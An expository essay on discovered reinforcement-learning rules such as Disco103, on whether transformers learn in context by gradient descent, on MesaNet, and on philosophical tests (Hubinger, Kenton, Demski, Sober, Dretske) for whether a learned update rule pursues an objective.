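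The target depends on the meta-network's memory as well as its weights, and this memory persists through an agent's lifetime. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested what the memory does in Disco103. In Catch, a small game in which a paddle must meet a falling ball, Luo multiplied every reward by the same constant, which doesn't change the best way to play. With its memory working, Disco103 trained good players at multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, Disco103 trained good players only at multipliers from 1 to 1,000.

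Luo then gave new agents the memory from another agent's training. When rewards were a thousandth of their normal size, a memory from training at the same scale led to a score of 0.93 (1 is perfect play), even when Luo held the memory fixed. A memory from training with rewards a million times larger led to a score of 0.02 when held fixed and 0.53 when free to change. The rule's weights were the same in every case. The effect depends on the task. In a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, Disco103 coped with all five reward scales even without its memory.

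### Could the rule be made readable?

Lion's update rule fits in three lines, so one might hope to compress a rule like LPG or Disco103 in the same way. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang et al., 2025) compares several ways of obtaining learned components for reinforcement learning. One is to train neural networks directly, with evolution strategies or meta-gradients. Two others start from those trained networks. Distillation trains new networks to imitate them, and symbolic search looks for formulas that reproduce their outputs. Another method has a language model propose rules as code, as *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) also does.

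The readable methods worked best when the component had few inputs. In one test, Goldie and colleagues replaced the formula that PPO, a widely used hand-designed rule, uses to limit how far each update can change the policy. The language model's versions did worse than the neural networks on the training tasks but better on new ones, probably because they stayed close to the original formula. A second test used OPEN, a learned optimizer for reinforcement learning that takes many more inputs, including how long training has gone on and whether a neuron has stopped responding. Both the language model and the formula search failed badly on the version without a memory.

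Goldie and colleagues did not attempt a formula for LPG. It has 19 inputs at each step, so a formula covering 20 steps would need 380 variables. Distilling LPG into another network of the same size or smaller raised its average score on new games, though the results varied a lot and the copies are no easier to interpret. They conclude that neural networks are practically the only option for rules with many inputs, but rate them worst for interpretability. They trained each component only once per setting, so the finer rankings could change with repetition, but the failures on OPEN were large.

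### Disco103 with a learning partner

All of DiscoRL's discovery environments had a single learner. The games could be random or difficult, but their rules did not change in response to the agent's training. When two agents learn together, each agent's updates change the situation the other faces.

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 on cooperative tasks of this kind. They compared it with MAPPO, a hand-designed multi-agent version of PPO, and with OPEN, in more than 1,800 training and evaluation runs. Most of the main comparisons used twelve matched sets of random seeds. To separate an agent's own progress from its partner's, Luo and Li saved both agents before and after training and tested all four pairings of the saved versions. They also paired the trained agents with ten partners those agents had not encountered in training.

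In a navigation task, a pair of agents trained with Disco103 for 131,000 steps improved its joint score by 1.07. When Luo and Li paired one trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than before training. Nearly all the apparent progress had come from the partner or from habits that only worked for that pair.

With eight times as much training, Disco103 slightly overtook MAPPO on the joint navigation score, 1.83 to 1.74. But MAPPO's pairs reached their goals together in 95% of episodes and Disco103's in only 68%. With unfamiliar partners, the figures were 95% and 46%. Agents earn credit for getting close, so Disco103's could score well without finishing the task.

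In another task, two agents hold a formation in the wind, and one can shelter the other. Luo and Li varied the strength of the sheltering effect and whether the partner learned from joint play or from a separate copy of the task. When the partner learned from joint play, Disco103's average score over training stayed around 0.3 at every strength. When the partner learned separately, the score fell from −0.17 without sheltering to −0.49 at the strongest setting. MAPPO scored between 0.45 and 0.56 in both cases. Luo and Li point out that Disco103's update does not account for how the agent's behaviour will change its partner's next update. That limitation also applies to MAPPO, so it cannot by itself explain why only Disco103 depended so heavily on joint play.

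The result most favourable to Disco103 comes from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score points by delivering soup. The pre-training scores in this table were calculated from the final scores and changes that Luo and Li report.

| Overcooked score | Disco103 | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| With its training partner, after training | 2.8 | 18.5 |
| With ten unfamiliar partners, before training | 13.3 | 12.8 |
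| With ten unfamiliar partners, after training | 10.0 | 3.0 |

Luo and Li emphasise that Disco103 scored more than three times as much as MAPPO with unfamiliar partners. They attribute this to rigid habits in MAPPO's agents, which spent 28% of the time colliding with or blocking those partners, compared with 13% for Disco103's agents. But Disco103, MAPPO and OPEN all left their agents worse at working with unfamiliar partners than they were before training. Two of the ten partners were hand-written programs that fetch, cook and deliver on their own, and they account for nearly all the points in the last two rows. An agent that does little can therefore score well by keeping out of the way. Disco103's agents had also learned much less of the task, since pairs of them delivered a soup in only 9% of episodes, against 47% for MAPPO's. The figures are as consistent with slow learning as with a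 particular ability to cooperate.

Luo and Li also report that Disco103's predictions stayed almost uniform throughout multi-agent training, which would mean that the predictions carried hardly any information. However, the paper gives their entropy as 8.485, while the 600 categories it describes allow at most log 600, or about 6.4. Until this discrepancy is explained, the measurement can't support much. When Luo and Li removed the loss that trains these predictions in a separate test, the agent's policy settled too early on a narrower range of actions. Training the predictions may therefore help even where the predictions themselves are uninformative.

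How well a discovered rule seems to adapt can also depend on the rest of the training setup. When Luo reversed the controls partway through training in the earlier Catch experiments, Disco103 recovered much better than DQN, but DQN was still training on a larger store of experience from before the switch. With stores of equal size, DQN did slightly better.

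## Can a network with fixed weights contain a learning algorithm?

Disco103's weights stay fixed while it trains an agent, and only its memory changes. In 2016, two groups tried a simpler arrangement, training a network with a memory to choose the actions itself, without a separate agent. With its weights frozen, this network still improved at each new task because its activations, the numbers a network computes while it runs, carried forward the results of earlier attempts.

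### Two experiments from 2016

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) argued in *RL²* that reinforcement learning was far too slow. An agent needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of continuous play to master an Atari game, while a human player needed two hours. They blamed the agent's lack of prior knowledge and proposed training one recurrent network on many related tasks, so that it learns how to learn them. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) proposed nearly the same remedy in the same month in *Learning to reinforcement learn*.

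The network's memory is a list of numbers h, called the hidden state. At each step,

new h = f(h, observation, last action, last reward)

next action drawn from π(new h)

where f and π are both parts of one network with weights θ. The hidden state starts blank on each new task and then carries over from step to step. Duan and colleagues also kept it from one attempt at a task to the next, so that what the agent found on its first trip through a maze could help on the second.

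The outer loop was an ordinary hand-designed reinforcement-learning algorithm. It changed θ to raise the total reward over the whole time spent on each task, including the first attempts. The tasks differed, and the input did not identify the current one. To score well, the network had to infer the task from the rewards and adjust its behaviour quickly.

### A two-armed bandit, trial by trial

The simplest test is a slot machine with two arms, known as a two-armed bandit. Each arm pays 1 with some fixed probability and otherwise nothing. Wang and colleagues drew both probabilities at random for every episode and gave the network 100 pulls per episode. Before each pull, the network received the last arm it had chosen, its payout and the trial number. Training lasted 20,000 episodes.

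Suppose someone played this game by keeping an estimate for each arm. When all payout probabilities between 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate after s payouts in n pulls is (s + 1)/(n + 2). An episode might begin like this:

| Trial | Arm pulled | Payout | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before play | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
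| 3 | B | 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

B did not pay on the last pull, but its estimate is still higher than A's, so the fifth pull should probably be B again. If A had paid on the first pull, its estimate would have risen to 0.67, and a player following the higher estimate would have stayed with A.

Nobody gave the network this formula, and its hidden state doesn't have to contain these numbers. But its input before the fifth pull contains only the last arm, B, and its reward, zero. Anything the network retains about the first three trials must be in h. That information is lost when h is reset for the next episode, and the weights have not changed.

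### What the frozen networks learned

Wang and colleagues tested their trained network on 300 new episodes with the learning rate set to zero. It lost less reward than two standard hand-designed strategies, UCB and Thompson sampling, but more than the Gittins index, the optimal method for this kind of problem. The results average the five best of 100 training runs, so they show what this kind of training can produce more than its typical result. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance.

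A fixed habit can't explain the scores that Duan and colleagues reported. With five arms and 100 pulls, random play scored 49.9 on average and the trained network scored 78.7. An agent that knew the best arm from the start would average 83.3. Each task had new reward probabilities, so any fixed order of pulls would average about 50. The other 29 points must come from information that the network gathered during the task.

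In the hardest setting, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned a total reward of 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins choices, and it matched the index. The network could therefore hold a better learning algorithm than the one reinforcement learning had found.

Wang and colleagues also adapted an experiment that the psychologist Harry Harlow had run on monkeys. In each episode the agent chose repeatedly between two images, one of which always gave a reward. The first choice had to be a guess. From the second trial on, successful networks always picked the rewarded image, even though the test images had never appeared in training and the weights were frozen. The weights could not have contained the answer for those images, so the network must have stored it in its activations. Even with the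 best settings, only 43% of training runs reached that level for the better of two network designs, and 26% for the other.

The learning algorithm inside the network can be quite different from the one that trained it. In one test, a target arm paid 5 and nine other arms paid 1 each. An eleventh arm paid at most 1, but its payout revealed which arm was the target. Pulling the eleventh arm first earns 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for one of the others. Even with only five pulls, though, using the first on the eleventh arm and the rest on the target earns an expected total of 20.55, while trying the other arms one by one earns 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and the target arm from then on.

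In another test the payout probabilities drifted during the episode, quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. A textbook learner for this situation uses

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payout − old estimate)

and should have a larger α when the probabilities change quickly, because old payouts soon become irrelevant. Wang and colleagues fitted this formula to the network's choices and found a higher α in the volatile episodes. The fit wasn't perfect, so the network was not running exactly this rule. But its effective learning rate did adapt to the episode, and that happened in the activations, while the outer loop's own learning rate was zero.

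### The rule and the agent in one network

A learned optimizer such as VeLO can train many different learners, and DiscoRL's meta-network can be saved separately from the agents it trains. RL² has no such separation. Its function f is an update rule, because it turns rewards into changes in the learner's state h. The function π turns h into actions. Both functions share the weights θ, and the outer loop trains them together. Copying f alone into another agent would be useless, because only this network's π has learned to act on h.

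Hoppmann and Scholz point out that the inner and outer stages of learning can still be distinguished in theory, although the policy is a single network. The outer stage changes θ and the inner stage changes h. The update rule and the agent, which are separate layers in a learned optimizer, are merged here, so the trained network is both the agent and the learning algorithm.

During training, the reward goes both to the outer algorithm, which uses it to adjust θ, and to the network as an input. Once the weights are frozen, the reward is only an input, and θ determines what the network does with it. The network here outputs an action, whereas in DiscoRL it would output a target for another network.

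### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Large language models are transformers, which handle memory differently. A transformer represents each piece of its input, called a token, as a list of numbers, and its attention layers update each token's list with information from the others. If a prompt contains a few worked examples, such as reviews labelled positive or negative, a language model often does better on the next case. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the weights.

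von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how an attention layer could learn from examples in this way. Take two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and a model that predicts y as w × x. Start from w = 0 and use the average of half the squared errors as the loss:

L(w) = average of (w × x − y)² / 2

The gradient is the average of (w × x − y) × x. At w = 0, the two examples contribute −2 × 1 = −2 and −4 × 2 = −8, so the gradient is −5. A step of size 0.1 changes w to 0 − 0.1 × (−5) = 0.5. For a new input x = 3, the model now predicts 1.5. The examples follow the rule y = 2x, so the right answer is 6, and one step has moved the prediction a quarter of the way from 0 to 6.

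In an attention layer, each example token supplies a key and a value, and the token for the new case supplies a query. The layer compares the query with every key and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match. Linear attention, a simplified version, uses the product of key and query directly as the weight. Let the keys be the x's of the examples, the values their y's, and the query the new x:

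prediction = 0.05 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.05 × (6 + 24) = 1.5

The factor 0.05 is the step size divided by the number of examples, and the layer's weights can contain it. The two calculations agree because they combine the same numbers in a different order. Gradient descent first adds up y × x over the examples to get the new w, 0.5, and then multiplies by 3. Attention multiplies each x by 3 first, then multiplies by y and adds up the results, so the new w never appears in the layer.

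The same layer can also update the example tokens by subtracting the new model's prediction from each target. The targets 2 and 4 become 1.5 and 3, which are the errors at w = 0.5. A second layer then adds 0.05 × (1.5 × 3 + 3 × 6) = 1.125 to the prediction, bringing it to 2.625. A second ordinary step of gradient descent would give w = 0.875 and the same prediction. Each further layer can therefore act as one more step.

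This construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on randomly generated regression tasks. It had the same loss as one step of gradient descent with the best step size. After rescaling, its weights were so close to the constructed ones that the average of the two sets worked equally well. When the inputs were larger than in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way. They also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had been trained to be applied only once. With a suitably reduced step, the loss kept falling as it did for gradient descent. A stack of several layers did better than plain gradient descent and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at every step.

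Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that if the inputs follow a standard bell curve in every direction, the weights with the lowest possible training loss make one linear attention layer perform exactly one step of gradient descent. This holds even when the true relation between x and y is a complicated curve, though the layer still fits a straight line. The researchers suggest that the architecture is the reason, because a layer this simple cannot exploit anything more complex.

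It is less clear whether the layer is an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition, which depends on internal structure. The layer's output equals that of an optimization step, but the layer computes it by multiplying and adding, without comparing candidate values of w. The squared error appears in the researchers' derivation but not in the layer.

### Asked for, or not?

People can build a learning algorithm into a network's architecture. They can also train the network on tasks that can't be done well without learning, as Duan and colleagues did with bandits and von Oswald and colleagues did with regression problems. A network trained for some other purpose may also develop a learning algorithm that nobody intended. Papers on in-context learning often treat evidence about one of these cases as if it applied to the others.

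von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, tried to get closer to the unasked case. They acknowledged that the regression training of 2022 had forced in-context learning on the network. This time they trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do, although the sequences were numbers from simulated physical-style systems and not text. They report that the trained networks fit a model to each sequence as it unfolds, using gradients, and they call this mechanism a mesa-optimizer.

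Part of the researchers' evidence concerns the early layers. To learn how one observation leads to the next, a network needs the two together as a training example, but the input supplied them one at a time. In the trained networks, they could recover the previous observation almost perfectly from the current token after the first attention layer. A gradient-based learner would need this pairing, but so would other ways of predicting the sequence, so the pairing alone is weak evidence for gradient descent. The sequences also rewarded fitting a new model to each one, so the training data came close to requiring a learner, though nobody explicitly specified one.

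Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of training mathematically in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*. They proved that under certain conditions on the data, next-item training produces an inner learner of this type. They also found that this learner recovers the true pattern behind the data only under a stricter condition, so training can produce an inner learner that is unable to learn its task properly.

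### Do large language models do this?

Researchers agree that language models use examples in a prompt, but disagree about how. Dai and colleagues argued in 2023 that models trained only on text respond to such examples much as they would to fine-tuning, which means training the weights further on the same examples. On their account, the prompt has the effect of gradient descent on the language model itself, which is a much stronger claim than saying that one layer can fit a straight line.

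*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) rechecked the evidence on the same 1.3-billion-parameter models. The main test compares how adding examples to the prompt changes each attention layer's output with how fine-tuning on those examples changes it. A similarity of 1 means that the two changes point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Over five datasets, the average similarity was about 0.09 both for the trained models and for models with random weights, which cannot learn from a prompt. Dai and colleagues had rescaled the outputs before comparing them, and Deutch and colleagues showed that this rescaling can give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25.

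A second measure, which compares changes in where the model attends, gave the claim more support. The trained models averaged 0.22 and the untrained ones 0.15, although the untrained models were slightly ahead on two of the five datasets. Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural mismatch. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, but in fine-tuning the change to an early layer also depends on later ones. A modified gradient descent that trains each layer without information from later layers resembled in-context learning more closely, averaging 0.17 instead of 0.10 on the first measure. That score is still low and indicates a loose resemblance at most.

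Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The strongest of their several arguments is about the order of examples. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result whatever order they come in. But when Shen and colleagues put eight examples into the prompt in ten different orders, the model's predictions varied noticeably. They varied more than after training with Adam or with a version of gradient descent that takes examples one at a time, both of which depend somewhat on order. This is good evidence against an exact match with any of these methods, but a different inner learning algorithm could be sensitive to order.

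They also compared the model's ten most likely next words after prompting and after fine-tuning, and found little overlap. Their own control weakens the conclusion, because versions of the model fine-tuned with different learning rates and training lengths also mostly had little overlap with one another, although all of them were trained by gradient descent.

Shen and colleagues also object that the 2022 construction requires weight matrices consisting almost entirely of zeros, while LLaMA's have far fewer. But von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that only certain products of the matrices need to match, and many different matrices have the same product. The objection about step size is harder to answer. In the worked example, the factor 0.05 was correct for two examples. If the prompt listed both examples twice, a layer with 0.05 fixed in its weights would predict 3 instead of 1.5,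 as if the step size had doubled. Shen and colleagues say the construction doesn't explain how a pretrained model would get this factor right for prompts of different lengths.

They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis. They also raise the possibility that a language model mostly recognises a familiar task from the examples and applies what it already knows. If so, the examples select an ability already in the weights from pretraining, and much less learning takes place in the activations than the improvement suggests. This explanation doesn't work for bandits with random payouts, because the network can't know beforehand which arm is best.

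These experiments used models that are small by 2026 standards, and they tested specifically for a match with gradient descent. They give good reason to reject the claim that prompting amounts to fine-tuning, but they don't rule out an inner learner in large language models. Still, the worry about unintended optimization depends on learning algorithms arising in networks that weren't explicitly trained to learn, and the evidence for this is much thinner than for networks that were.

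### Building the optimizer in

von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, took the direct route and wrote an optimizer into the architecture. MesaNet is a language model whose attention layers each fit a small linear model to the text so far. Several earlier architectures do something similar with one gradient step per token. A MesaNet layer instead solves the whole problem again at every token, finding the linear model with the lowest error on everything it has read, apart from older material that it has learned to discount.

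With the two examples from before, the layer would choose w to minimise half the sum of the squared errors plus λ × w²/2, where λ is a learned number that discourages large values of w. The solution is

w = (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) / (1² + 2² + λ) = 10 / (5 + λ)

If λ is 1, then w is 1.67 and the prediction for x = 3 is 5. If λ is close to 0, the prediction is close to the correct answer of 6. A single small gradient step gave 1.5. In a real layer, w is a large matrix, so MesaNet finds the solution with a standard iterative solver called the conjugate gradient method, usually in 30 steps.

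The largest MesaNet had 1 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens of text. It recalled facts from the prompt with 41.8% accuracy, which was better than the other architectures with fixed-size memory but worse than an ordinary transformer of the same size, which reached 52.3%. On a word-unscrambling task with 100 examples in the prompt, MesaNet scored 10.1% and the transformer 7.0%. MesaNet needs extra computation every time it runs.

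Because the solver is an explicit part of the program, researchers can reduce the number of steps it runs and measure the effect. Running fewer steps in every layer made the predictions worse, especially late in a text, where there is more to fit. Letting each layer stop as soon as its solution was accurate enough reduced the average to about nine steps with no loss in performance. No one has a comparable way to adjust whatever an ordinary language model does with the examples in a prompt.

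In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues discussed a similar case, TreeQN, a game-playing agent with a built-in planning search. They described it as an optimizer by design and suggested that a sufficiently flexible network might learn such a search by itself. MesaNet is partly designed and partly learned. People chose the solver and decided that it should minimise squared error, but ordinary training on text sets the keys and values, which determine what each layer predicts and which inputs it uses. As von Oswald and colleagues put it, training discovers the objectives but not the optimizers. Those objectives differ widely within one model. In nearly every layer, the problems in one or two of the parallel units become harder to solve as the text gets longer, while those in the other units stay easy.

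## What would show that an update rule pursues an objective?

MesaNet's objective is easy to find because people wrote the solver and its squared error into the program. VeLO, Disco103 and bandit-playing networks contain no explicit objective, so claiming that one of them does or doesn't pursue an objective requires a test. Researchers have proposed several tests, which can produce different results for the same system.

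### Searching inside

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through options and scores them by an objective it represents. They admit that this is hard to check, because neural networks are hard to interpret and no general, precise definition of "optimizer" exists. They also assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

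Showing that an update rule pursues an objective requires looking at how it works inside. Hubinger and colleagues use "behavioral objective" for the objective a perfect observer would infer from a system's behaviour, and arguably everything has one. For example, a bottle cap perfectly maximises a score that is 1 for whatever the bottle cap does and 0 for anything else. Finding an objective that fits VeLO's updates would therefore be very weak evidence that VeLO pursues it.

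There is also an argument about where to expect search. Measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates. An outer process has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend f(x) of them on a system that does x bits of search by itself in every situation, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

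(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose building each bit of inner search uses 10 bits that could otherwise go to tuning the optimizer for particular kinds of situation. With 5 kinds, each one loses 2 bits of tuning and gains 1 bit of search, so the search isn't worth building. With 100 kinds, each one loses only 0.1 bits and still gains 1, so it is. By this reasoning, VeLO is more likely than Celo2 to contain a search, because its training tasks were much more varied. But Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and they also expect limits on running time to favour ready-made heuristics over search. A learned optimizer runs at every training step, so its designers have to limit how much computation it uses.

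### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it is not an agent by this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy and it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, that probability drops to 0.3, and the mouse should go left. It should also go left if the cheese is still on the right 90% of the time but the ice now carries the mouse to the side it didn't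 choose 75% of the time. In both cases, the mouse needs some way to learn about the change, such as repeated trials.

The same experiments can identify the goal. The ice matters to the mouse only because the mouse's position decides whether it gets the cheese. If position no longer affected that, the mouse would have no reason to respond to changes in the ice. The location of the cheese would still matter even if eating the cheese had no further effects, and Kenton and colleagues treat this as the sign of an objective. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) uses adaptation to infer causal relationships rather than goals. In its simulations, a doctor changes treatments when researchers intervene on diseases that the researchers cannot observe directly. From the changes in treatment alone, they can infer how the diseases cause one another, with high accuracy even when the doctor's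 choices are some way from optimal.

A thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most reinforcement-learning agents. The trained policy is frozen and generally fails, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

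*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes looking for a consistent way to read a machine's internal states as beliefs about the hidden part of a POMDP, which is a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden. This approach doesn't consider how the machine was made, so a frozen update rule could qualify as pursuing an objective regardless of the outer loop that produced it. The proposal is very permissive in one respect, because even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which it acts on the hidden state.

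### Predicting it as an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg turn the question into a comparison of explanations. A device description gives a system's reactions to its inputs directly, while an agent description gives a goal and derives the actions from it. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, assign to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions.

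Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, tested this by moving a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device descriptions, the triangle reacted to the square in front of it and its own last move. Under the agent descriptions, it headed for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions gave its path a probability about 940 times higher than the device descriptions did. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions made the path more than 200 million times more probable than the agent descriptions did. They also gave the higher probability when the triangle followed the walls, although an observer might be tempted to say that it wanted to avoid them. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach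 the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed.

The result depends on which descriptions are available. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the device descriptions came out ahead until Orseau and colleagues allowed agent descriptions to include a change of goal. They accept that the answer is relative to the observer's knowledge and abilities. They consider a thermostat borderline because "start heating if it's cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

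Kenton and colleagues object that this method is based only on what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. They also point out that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, describing them by a goal is no shorter than listing them.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, a 2019 response to "Risks from Learned Optimization", Abram Demski argues that "optimizer" covers two different things, selection and control. A selection process can try any option, gets a score for each one, and is judged only by its final choice. A heat-seeking missile, his example of control, has only one flight. Every correction affects what it can do next, and it can't go back to try another path. A controller doesn't need an internal representation of its target.

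Hubinger and colleagues restricted their definition to selection. Demski thinks this leaves out somewhat agent-like things such as plants, which achieve complicated results without any apparent search. A trained system could also push hard towards a harmful result in this way, although it wouldn't plan a betrayal in advance.

Search and control often contain each other. A chess program faces a control problem because it can't take back its moves, but it chooses each move by search. A clever search has to decide which option to try next, which is a control problem because each trial uses computation it can't get back. A learned optimizer similarly decides where in parameter space the learner goes next.

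Demski considers defining selection as optimization in which only the end result counts, and control as optimization in which every outcome along the way counts. By that definition, training would be selection under VeLO's meta-objective, the final loss, and closer to control under Celo2's, the average loss. It seems odd to classify the two networks differently because of how an outer loop scored them, since they do much the same job. Demski isn't satisfied with this definition either, because evolution is clearly selection but seems to count as control. He suggests that selection and control may be better seen as two ways of analysing a system than as two kinds of system, and says he is still somewhat confused about the distinction.

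### Four cases

An update rule's actions are the changes it makes to the learner, so one way to apply the adaptation test is to reverse every change before it reaches the learner and see whether the rule compensates. Consider gradient descent on L = θ²/2, starting from θ = 2 with a learning rate of 0.1. With its steps reversed, θ moves to 2.2 and then 2.42, while the loss rises from 2 to 2.42 and then 2.93. Gradient descent never corrects for the reversal.

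| Test | Plain gradient descent | Frozen learned optimizer (VeLO) | Discovered reinforcement-learning rule (Disco103) | In-context reinforcement learner (bandit network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches internally by an explicit criterion | Yes, if the test covers the whole training process, which searches for parameters with a low loss. The formula alone compares nothing. | The training that it drives is a search. Whether its LSTMs run another search is unknown. | The agent's training is a search, but its main target exists only in the rule's weights. Whether the rule itself searches is unknown. | Unknown. It learns during an episode, but that doesn't show that it compares options internally. |
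| Adapts if its actions have different effects | No. With its steps reversed, it raises the loss. | Unclear. Its weights can't change, but it receives the loss and might react when the loss rises. | Unclear. Its memory adjusts to the size of rewards, but that is a change in its inputs. | Yes, within the range of its training. When different arms pay, it chooses differently. |
| Better described as an agent than as a device | No. One line of arithmetic predicts every step. | Possibly. "Wants a low loss at the end" is short, but leaves most details of each update open. | Possibly. "Wants the agent to earn more" predicts the general direction, but few exact targets. | Borderline. "Wants payouts" predicts its choices well, but so may a short formula for estimating each arm. |
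| Selection or control | Selection, in Demski's view. | Control within a selection process, because it chooses the next parameters to try. | Control within a selection process. Its targets also affect what experience the agent collects next. | Control, because every pull counts towards the total. |

Only the bandit network clearly passes the adaptation test on its own, and even that depends on what counts as its policy. Its weights define one fixed function from the history of pulls and payouts to the next choice. The network never adapts if that function is its policy, but it adapts in every episode if its policy is the choice of arm it settles on after a few pulls. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on which variables researchers include and how finely they divide up the system.

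"Discovering Agents" gives an example that resembles DiscoRL. In actor-critic learning, the critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor uses those predictions to choose what to do. At a fine level of detail, the paper's method finds two agents. The actor's objective is a high score from the critic, and the critic's objective is an accurate prediction. At a coarser level, the method finds one agent, whose objective is reward. Similarly, a Disco103 agent on its own is trained mainly to match the meta-network's targets, but the agent and meta-network together look more like something trained to earn reward. One difference is that the critic adapts when the game changes, while the weights of Disco103's meta-network stay fixed.

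### A deadline without a goal

If VeLO's users froze it and then decided they cared about the average loss over a run instead of the final loss, VeLO's updates would still allow a high loss halfway through. Rerunning the outer loop with the new meta-objective would produce a different rule. By Kenton and colleagues' test, VeLO is therefore in the same position as the thermostat, because the rule and the outer loop adapt only as a combined system.

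But VeLO also adjusts its steps in anticipation of the planned end of a run, and the loss drops sharply just before it. Describing VeLO as an agent easily explains this drop, because the outer loop rewarded a low final loss.

A hand-written schedule can adjust to a deadline too. Take a learning rate of

α = 0.1 × (1 − t/T)

where t is the current step and T is the planned number of steps. At step 500 the rate is 0.05 if T is 1,000, and 0.095 if T is 10,000. The schedule depends on the deadline, but it plainly has no goal. The people who wrote it were thinking about the end of training, and the formula carries out their decision.

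A stronger test would disturb VeLO's learner halfway through a run, for example by adding noise to the learner's parameters. The schedule above would continue unchanged. If VeLO changed its later steps to recover the lost progress by the deadline, it would at least behave like the missile, which uses feedback to correct its course. If it also compensated when its updates had the opposite effect, it would pass the adaptation test that gradient descent fails.

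### Is being selected for an effect the same as aiming at it?

An outer loop produces an update rule because of the rule's effects on training. Philosophers of biology have long argued about whether such a history gives something a purpose and, if so, what that purpose is.

Elliott Sober used a toy to explain one of the main distinctions, between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* it. *From Toys to Games* describes the toy as having four platforms, with holes that get narrower towards the bottom, and balls of different sizes and colours. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom after some shaking. This is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because the balls get through the holes by being small. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) says more generally that there is selection for a trait when having it causes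 organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait when organisms that have it are fitter on average, whatever the cause.

Jerry Fodor argued that selection for a trait requires either a Mother Nature who chooses intentionally or laws about which traits are fitter. Sober replies that the sorting toy needs no intentions, and that Fodor accepts that its mechanism makes it sort by one property and not the other. An outer loop can therefore select for a low final loss without aiming at it.

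Knowing exactly what effect an outer loop selected for doesn't tell us whether the selected rule aims at that effect, or has any objective at all. In the maze with red doors, training selected for reaching doors, but the resulting agent might be the one that searches for red things.

### Dretske on learning and ancestry

Fred Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) adds a distinction between learning and natural selection. Ludwig's *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993) introduces the problem behind this distinction with an example. When Ludwig raised an arm to switch on a computer, the movement presumably had a complete neurological explanation, which raises the question of what is left for a desire or intention to explain.

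Dretske answers by distinguishing the event that triggers a movement from the history that made that event trigger it. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever when it hears a tone, because pressing earns food only then. Some state in its brain indicates the tone and now causes the pressing. That state acquired this role because it indicated the tone, so what it indicates helps explain why the rat presses.

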